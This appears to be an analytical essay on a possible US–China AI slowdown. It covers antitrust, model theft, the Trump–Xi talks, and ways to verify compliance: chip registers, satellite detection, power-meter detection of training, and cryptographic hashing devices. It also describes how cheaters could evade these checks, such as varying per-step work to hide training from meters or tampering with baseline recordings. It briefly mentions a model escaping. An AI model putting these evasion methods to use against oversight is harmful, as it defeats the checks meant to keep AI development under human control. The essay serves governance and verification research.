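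Common security rules are much easier to adopt under antitrust law than a joint slowdown. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and courts generally judge joint technical standards by their actual effects on competition. AI companies could therefore start working together to protect their models well before they are allowed to coordinate a slowdown, which is the order that follows from Christiano's argument.

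### What Trump and Xi agreed

President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington on 24 September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the White House account of the September meeting, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the countries set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" about the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due by November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

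Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders agreed at the November meeting that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This resembles a statement by President Biden and Xi in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new principle covers many more decisions but requires less, since a human can be involved without being in control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders also agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without going into what it means.

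None of these results limits how fast anyone may develop AI. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, while Xi asked for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). The United States had tightened its chip restrictions just before the leaders met, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the big disputes that the meeting left open.

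The incident channel might still be useful during a slowdown. If a model escaped or a criminal group stole one, either government could use the channel to warn the other not to mistake the resulting attacks for an act of war. A government is much less likely to use it to admit that its own spies have a stolen model.

### What China asks for

Xi repeated in both meetings that AI must stay under human control, which has been China's official position for several years. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 asks governments to ensure this and to make systems that people can review, monitor and trace. China followed it in July 2025 with an action plan for global AI governance and a proposal for a world AI cooperation organisation, probably to be based in Shanghai.

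So Chinese policy gives a safety agreement something to build on. But the 2023 document also says that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, whatever their size or political system. It opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development, as well as technological monopolies and coercive measures that disrupt the supply chain. Amodei's second step, an agreement among companies in democratic countries, could easily look to China like an exclusive group, and American export controls are clearly the sort of coercive measure the document opposes.

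Open release is another likely problem. The 2025 plan encourages international cooperation on open-source AI, and China's developers have won customers around the world by publishing their weights. If an agreement let Moonshot publish a model at the agreed limit, anyone could use that model, including people who hadn't signed the agreement. But China would have to give up one of its few advantages over American companies if the agreement banned publication, while those companies kept selling access to their models.

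These documents are diplomatic statements that don't bind Chinese developers. They are better evidence of which terms China would publicly reject than of how much it would slow down in practice.

### The problem of second place

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, so to get a mutual deal, the United States must be prepared to threaten throttling.

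Whether an agreement leaves China in second place depends on what it limits. It could limit speed, or it could set a ceiling on ability. Suppose the United States is six months ahead, each country normally makes a month's worth of progress every month, and China doesn't learn anything from American models unless it steals one. After a year, the positions would be:

| Arrangement | Without a theft | If China steals the best American model and methods on the first day |
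|---|---|---|
| Both go at full speed | United States ahead by 6 months' work | Level |
| Both go at half speed | United States ahead by 6 months' work | Level |
| Only the United States goes at half speed | Level | China ahead by 6 months' work |
| Neither may go beyond the present American level | Level | Level |

A shared speed limit keeps the American lead, so the United States would accept it more readily than China would. It also gives China a strong reason to steal models, since a single theft would close a gap that China could never close by honest work under the agreement. Under a ceiling on ability, a theft would only give China a model six months before it would have built one anyway. A ceiling is therefore much less vulnerable to leaks and much more acceptable to China, but it would require the United States to give up its lead in ability, though not its lead in compute.

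Amodei wants a slowdown that doesn't sacrifice the American lead. If Goldstein and Salib are right about China, he can have one among American companies, but probably not with China unless somebody pressures it.

### What could the United States threaten?

The most obvious thing to restrict is China's supply of advanced chips. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement would make China's compute relative to the United States about 40% lower in 2027 than if China could rent American chips through American cloud providers. In 2030, it would be about 70% lower if China's own chip production grows slowly and about 40% lower if it grows quickly. The threat of restricting supply would therefore keep much of its force for several years.

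China also has to believe the threat, which may be hard when many chips have already got past American restrictions. It must expect relief if it complies, too. Amodei wants to maintain export controls while seeking cooperation. If the controls stay in place whatever China does, they may preserve the American lead, but they give China no reason to slow down. To use the controls as Goldstein and Salib suggest, a government would have to be willing to loosen them in return for a deal.

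Leaks from American companies weaken the American side in this bargain. Suppose China is six months behind and expects copying to reduce the gap to three months over the next two years. An agreement that fixed the gap at six months would then be worse for China than no agreement. The same agreement would look attractive if China expected better American security and tighter chip controls to widen the gap to twelve months. If leaks were helping it catch up, China would have a reason to put off an agreement until it had done so, even if it then became more willing to sign one.

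Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagree widely about how soon an intelligence explosion might come, but both think the United States should stop antagonising China. Pressure can backfire, as they seem to fear, because a government that feels cornered may spend more on chips and research and trust its rival's promises less. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the latest chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington to test the present truce.

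The two positions overlap more than they appear to. Better security for American models improves the American bargaining position without threatening China or taking anything it has a right to. Sanctions, public accusations and new chip controls do antagonise China. The United States could first make its models hard to steal, see how much that achieves, and keep the tougher measures in case China refuses an agreement. The drawback is that companies may need years to build security against a state, while the Commerce Department can announce a chip rule overnight.

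### Ten years of Plan A

The most ambitious kind of agreement is often called Plan A. Kokotajlo uses the name in the title of *AI 2040: Plan A*, and Scott Alexander uses it for a pause that everyone joins. In Greenblatt's version, governments reach a strong international agreement that mostly ends the race and gives safety researchers about ten years.

Secrecy can't protect an agreement for ten years. If the chance of theft is 1% each month, the chance of getting through ten years without a theft is only about 30%, and at 3% each month it is below 3%. An agreement that long has to work even after a model leaks, so it would have to rely mainly on knowing where the large concentrations of chips are and what their owners are doing with them.

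Better methods make even that harder. Historically, the compute needed for a given level of performance has halved every eight months. If that continued for ten years, it would halve 15 times, and a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about three. The trend is unlikely to continue that long, especially if the best researchers have stopped looking for improvements. But even at a quarter of the historical rate, the same run would need only about 7,400 chips after ten years, which a medium-sized company or a small government could buy.

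An agreement lasting a year or two could focus on chips and large training runs. A ten-year agreement would also have to restrain research into better methods, or keep lowering the number of chips at which its rules begin to apply. Either would be far more intrusive. Research would also be harder to monitor than data centres, which governments can count, because a researcher can work out a better algorithm on a whiteboard.

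### Who would have to join?

A slowdown agreement might at first need only two governments, the United States and China. Copying a model lets someone use it, but improving on it takes a lot of compute, and these two countries control about 90% of it. An agreement between them would cover nearly everyone who could advance the frontier in the next year or two. More governments would need to join as the necessary compute fell. An agreement aimed at preventing misuse would need more members from the start, because a terrorist with a stolen model needs only a few dozen chips to use it.

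A slowdown has to include every developer near the frontier in each country, because any developer that keeps racing also produces better models for others to steal.

Britain wants to start with the G20, a wide group that includes both the United States and China. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". According to Burnham's office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. These principles don't limit the speed of AI development, so a country could accept all of them without slowing down.

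The compact might help containment most by having members disclose incidents. If a government learned quickly that a frontier model had leaked, it could repair vulnerable systems before the thief attacked them. The compact's members would need to agree on who receives incident reports, because 20 governments are too many to trust with the details of an unrepaired flaw. Trump's opposition to global rules is a more immediate obstacle, although Xi's request for human control is close to what Burnham proposes.

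### An American ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would rather ban the most dangerous systems. According to the magazine Reason, their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason argues that it would also criminalise some of today's AI. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Democrats will control both houses from January, but a ban would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house.

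An American law would solve two of the problems above, because it would bind every company on American territory, including those that don't want to slow down, and companies that obey a law don't need an antitrust exemption. It would also leave Chinese developers with fewer new American models to learn from. If half their speed comes from learning from those models, they would need twelve months instead of six to close a six-month gap during a complete American halt.

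The law couldn't recall models that have already spread, such as Kimi K3, and it would make the best models companies still hold more tempting to thieves. Some researchers might also move abroad and take their knowledge with them. For these reasons, a ban would work much better with a security standard for existing models. A unilateral ban would probably also need a date when Congress must decide whether other countries have followed.

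The narrower ban and Amodei's speed limit are both meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and both leave companies free to sell the models they have. They differ mainly on whether AI systems may improve their successors slowly or not at all. Congress seems more likely to reach a compromise on that question than on the choice between a total ban and no law.

### Do accusations of theft get in the way?

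The American and Chinese governments have kept talking despite disputes over distillation, theft and spying. American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation in September, the month of the Washington meeting, and in October the State Department imposed sanctions over Linwei Ding's thefts. *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Nvidia spying affair was still an issue when Trump went to Shenzhen, yet Xi used the occasion to ask for cooperation on AI.

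The accusations may still affect what the talks can achieve. American politicians who have just heard that China copies everything will find it hard to defend a deal that relies on Chinese promises. Chinese officials who see the accusations as an excuse for more restrictions may suspect that a shared security rule is another such restriction.

An earlier agreement suggests that accusations can also help. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and in the summer of 2015 the Obama administration prepared sanctions. That September, Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. The security company FireEye later found that Chinese intrusions had fallen sharply, although the decline had started in 2014. By 2018 American officials said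 that China had broken the agreement.

A few years of reduced theft would be a good result for a slowdown that needs only a year or two. The 2015 agreement also avoided accusing either side of theft by binding both governments equally. An AI version could cover weights and training methods, and each government could promise to punish companies on its own territory that buy stolen weights or methods. The 2015 text dealt with commercial theft and left ordinary spying alone. An AI version would need to go further, since a state might steal a frontier model for military reasons.

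The two sides would also have to decide what to do about distillation, since they disagree about whether it is theft. They might make more progress by leaving that question open and agreeing on something narrower, such as a ban on fraudulent accounts.

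## Could each side check that the other had slowed down?

In the earlier example of a trust dilemma, a country that badly feared losing would hold back only if it was at least 71% sure that the other would too. Suppose it starts out 50% sure, and inspectors would catch a cheater 80% of the time and never accuse an honest country. If the inspectors find nothing, the country can be 83% sure, which is above the 71% it needs, so it holds back. Roussel and colleagues accept that without a way to check, a moratorium might not be feasible even if it is in both countries' interest.

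*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concludes that nobody can yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but that governments probably could after a few years of serious work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, 2025) similarly lists research problems that need significant progress first. Newer technical work is promising, but much of it consists of designs, simulations and small experiments.

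### What leaves a trace

AI development depends on chips, data and algorithms, and chips are by far the easiest to monitor. They are physical objects that use a lot of electricity, give off a lot of heat and come from very few places. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced chips, and that only three firms make the fast memory they need.

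Weights and methods are much harder to track. A trillion-parameter model fits on a pocket-sized drive, and a researcher can carry a method in their head. Satellites can't detect either, and searching every data centre in a country wouldn't prove that nobody had a copy at home.

Inspectors also find it easier to confirm that something exists than that it doesn't, so a government that shows them its data centres still can't show that it has no secret one. Harack and colleagues suggest getting around this partly by counting AI chips. The world has a limited number of them, so the more a country can account for, the smaller any secret project must be.

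### Finding the chips

Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace all but about a million, which would still be enough for a large secret project. Nanos and colleagues believe restricted chips have reached China, and by the earlier estimate these would number roughly 750,000, so existing controls miss many chips.

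Governments could keep a register of new chips from the factory onwards and check where each one is. *Tracking AI Chips*, from the Georgetown research centre CSET, favours a system in which a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres from the server. Inspectors would then follow up suspicious results in person.

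CSET thinks that verifying chips' locations is affordable and would produce useful leads, but that people have paid too little attention to its shortcomings. The system would show where a chip is but not what it is doing. Even if Congress requires such checks through the Chip Security bill, the government may struggle to follow up the leads because the office that enforces export controls is extremely short of resources, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. An agreement with China would also need a register of the chips that China makes itself.

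Satellites can help find undeclared chips. If the owner isn't trying to hide the site, satellites can usually detect one with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip that researchers often use as a unit), mainly by its cooling equipment. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that.

Whether this is good enough depends on what the agreement forbids. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably cause human extinction. Their draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for those above 10²². If an H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations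 a second, about 40% of its maximum, a hidden site would reach the higher limit in the times below:

| H100s at the site | Power | What it looks like from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling towers beside a fairly small building | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | 1 month |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A shipping container | 10 months |
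| 16 | About 0.02 megawatts | Nothing unusual | 5 years |

A site that satellites would probably miss could therefore break the limit within a month. To prevent this, the draft would require monitoring of any group of more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Groups that small can't be found from the air, so the rule would depend on registers, sales records and informants. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of enforcement to fail as less compute is needed. They also find that existing proposals focus less on this search than on monitoring known sites.

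Spies and whistleblowers could find some of what satellites miss. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier research, few enough for governments to interview many of them and notice if a group disappears from public life. But a government running a secret project would choose loyal staff and keep them away from interviewers. If a spy discovered the project, the other government might hesitate to reveal it, because doing so could expose the spy. Secret projects will also need fewer people as AI does more of the research, which leaves fewer potential whistleblowers.

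### Watching the chips that everyone knows about

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that simple methods would be enough to verify a slowdown. Inspectors would work alongside staff in laboratories and data centres, question them and examine the hardware, while AI agents would search company records for violations. The paper compares carrying out an unapproved training run under these conditions to taking off from a runway without air-traffic control noticing. This seems reasonable for known sites in a country that wants the inspections to succeed, and so for a slowdown among American companies. The methods would do little to find undisclosed sites.

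A complete halt is the easiest thing to check, since a data centre that draws almost no power isn't training anything. Pacing is harder to check because companies would keep serving customers, often on chips that could also train a new model. Inspectors couldn't keep checking millions of chips in person, so Harack and colleagues propose that they examine a site once and then return for random checks, with instruments monitoring it the rest of the time.

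A power meter might be enough to recognise training. In a large run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, about once a second, so their power draw rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on a data centre's entire supply. When the operator wasn't hiding anything, the meter detected training in at least 96% of five-minute periods, with a 1% rate of false alarms. The best method of hiding training they found, varying the amount of work in each step, worked in up to 73% of periods. But over a whole day the meter still detected at least 87% of runs that used this method, and in small experiments the method increased the compute needed for training to at least nearly double.

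Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used real measurements, though from only one chip running small models. The software learned what permitted work looks like and raised an alarm at anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds. But an operator can sabotage the system by secretly training while inspectors record the permitted work. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm's threshold, the system stopped detecting one kind of hidden training and gave no sign of a problem. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording closely.

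Another option is for inspectors to allow fast connections within small groups of chips but only slow ones between groups. This could slow training, because the results that chips exchange can take up about as much data as the model itself. For a one-terabyte model, a single exchange over a 100-megabit-per-second connection would take about 22 hours instead of a second or so. Serving customers requires sending far less data between groups, because a small group can hold the whole model and send out only its answers.

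Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include limits of this kind. Scher and Thiergart (2025) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that better ways of training across scattered clusters could undermine these limits. Reinforcement learning is also hard to police, because a model spends much of that training writing answers, as it does when serving customers.

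Finally, developers could keep records of their declared training runs, including the code, the data and copies of the model from different stages. Inspectors could rerun a few randomly chosen stages and check whether the results match. This can expose a false declaration, but only afterwards, and it requires access to the things developers most want to protect.

### Why a limit on compute gets weaker

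Suppose an agreement caps training at a fixed amount of compute, and better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability each year. After two years, a developer that stays within the cap can do four times as much effective training as at the start. Scher and colleagues use a faster historical estimate, in which the compute needed falls to a third each year, so the developer could do nine times as much. To keep ability constant at that rate, negotiators would have to lower the cap from 10²⁴ operations to about 10²³ within two years, and inspectors would have to find hidden sites about a ninth as large.

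The draft therefore also bans research that would lead towards superintelligence. It would let inspectors check that permitted training runs use only approved methods, since a new method would be evidence of forbidden research. But the ban can't stop a country from stealing methods that others developed before the agreement. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the necessary compute by a factor of about seven. If a company is still keeping an advance of that size secret, a country that stole it would gain about two years of ordinary progress at once.

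A copied model weakens the cap even more, because its owner can start from there instead of from nothing. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is above the draft's limit. Training a similar model on another 300 billion tokens, the rough size of Alibaba's haul from Claude, would take only about 2% as much, or 8 × 10²² operations. That is even below the draft's stricter limit of 10²³ for further training of an existing model. Sixteen H100s, the most that anyone could keep unmonitored, would need about 20 years to train R1 from scratch but only about five months for the additional training. (They don't have enough memory to adjust all the weights of a model that large in the usual way, so a developer would have to adjust a small share of them or use a smaller model.)

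The draft would require approval for that additional training, but inspectors would first have to know about it. And a thief may not need to train the model at all. Scher and colleagues say an agreement should begin before anyone has built an AI that could cause a catastrophe through use alone, or automate much of AI research. Otherwise governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which would be far more intrusive. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues thought their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then. That is more doubtful now, since AI already helps build its successors and could keep finding better ways to do so on chips that inspectors think are serving customers.

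### How long a cheater would need

Nuclear inspectors pay close attention to breakout time, roughly how long a country would need to build a weapon once it decided to. The shorter this is, the more often they have to check. For AI, breakout time is how long a cheater would need to gain a decisive advantage. An agreement protects the other side only if it can detect cheating and respond within that time.

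Suppose a country at the agreed level of ability would need 12 months of secret work. Inspectors and spies have a 30% chance of noticing it in any given month, and the other side then needs a month to respond. A stolen model changes the odds a lot:

| Where the cheater starts | Breakout time | Chance that the other side notices in time |
|---|---|---|
| At the agreed level | 12 months | 98% |
| With a stolen model that is halfway to the goal | 6 months | 83% |
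| With a stolen model that also triples its research speed | 2 months | 30% |

A government whose model has been stolen may not realise that cheating has become harder to catch. Inspectors who monitor chips can't tell that somebody has copied a file, so they would have nothing to notice until the thief started using the model. A government that didn't know about the theft could think it had a year to catch a cheater when it had only two months.

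Monitoring helps even when it doesn't catch anyone, because hiding slows the cheater down. In small experiments by Kimpson and colleagues, varying the work to hide training from a power meter required about two to four times as much compute. If that holds for larger runs, a two-month training run on the same chips would take four to seven months.

A country could also cheat openly by expelling the inspectors and using all its data centres for research. The other side would notice immediately but might not have time to do much about it. China has more reason to worry about this than the United States, which has several times as much compute and so probably a shorter breakout time. Scher and colleagues considered proposing to dismantle the world's AI chips and the factories that make them, which might lengthen the breakout time to a decade or more. They decided against it, mainly so that people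 could keep using existing AI.

### Inspectors and spies want to see the same things

Security that keeps out a foreign state's spies also stops that state from seeing whether a developer has slowed down, so the developer would have to let inspectors in to prove that it had. But a government may refuse inspections even if it isn't cheating. Harack and colleagues give the example of Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security services to attack him.

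They are less worried about inspectors in data centres, who could see little beyond the layout, equipment and cables they came to check. But this information may be more sensitive than it sounds, since Linwei Ding stole much the same kind from Google. Interviews with researchers would be riskier, because a researcher could let an important idea slip. The AI agents that AI Frontiers suggests using would search the company records a spy would most like to read.

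The best-developed answer to this problem uses cryptography. A computer can turn any file into a short string called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, while even a tiny change gives a different one, and nobody can work out the file from the hash. A check could then work as follows:

1. Devices on a data centre's cables record a hash of everything that goes in or out.
2. The developer keeps the data, and the other country receives only the hashes.
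3. Later, the other country picks some of the hashes at random, and the developer sends the matching data to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and guard together.
4. Software that both countries have examined confirms that the data match the hashes, then tests whether the work was allowed.
5. Only the result leaves the building.

A fairly small sample is enough to catch a large violation. If 1% of the records come from forbidden training, checking 300 records at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one from that 1%.

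The chips could produce the hashes themselves, using the confidential computing features that some already have. But nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so China might suspect that American chips contain hidden circuits, and the United States might suspect the same of Chinese chips. Separate devices can be much simpler, and Harack and colleagues think engineers might build and install some of them after as little as several months of focused work.

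Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed such a device in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. It uses a passive splitter to copy the light in optical cables, so neither country has to trust the other's processor. It also removes messages hidden in the timing or format of the data. They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The device could also help against theft of model weights, because sending them out through those cables would leave a record.

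The neutral data centre is harder. It would receive code, training data and perhaps weights from both countries, so many intelligence agencies would want to break into it. Harack and colleagues say researchers still need to work out a realistic plan for keeping it secure. Developers could wait to send their data until the secrets in it were less valuable, but the delay would give a cheater more time before the data was checked.

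### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Nuclear arms control shows that hostile countries can agree to intrusive checks. Until 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union relied on their own satellites and intelligence services to verify their nuclear agreements. That year's treaty on intermediate-range missiles let each side send inspectors to the other's sites, and a 1991 treaty on long-range weapons had a 500-page verification protocol. The inspectors visited places far more secret than most data centres. Making advanced chips, like making highly enriched uranium, also takes large, specialised facilities that few countries have, which helps with verification.

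But missing uranium leaves the inventory short, whereas a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place. A chip can also switch between permitted and forbidden work in seconds, unlike a missile.

The amount of uranium needed for a bomb has also stayed fairly stable. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, uses a benchmark of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. If that amount had fallen by two-thirds every year, as the compute needed for a given AI ability has, it would be about 100 grams after five years, and inspectors would have to search for a piece of metal the size of a marble.

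For research methods, biological weapons are a closer comparison, because a small, ordinary-looking laboratory can do forbidden work. The 1972 convention banning them has no formal verification system, partly because inspectors would have learned the trade secrets of civilian biotechnology companies. The great powers accepted this because they doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. Governments that think AI could decide the balance of power would probably want better protection. They might act more as they did with chemical weapons, when they spent decades solving the verification problem before agreeing to a ban.

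Scher and colleagues suggest starting with transparency measures and adding stricter controls as political support grows. Nuclear arms control developed similarly, but the superpowers took 15 years to get from their first limits on long-range missiles, in 1972, to inspections of each other's missile sites. AI negotiators are unlikely to have that long, because the sites they need to find get smaller as methods improve.
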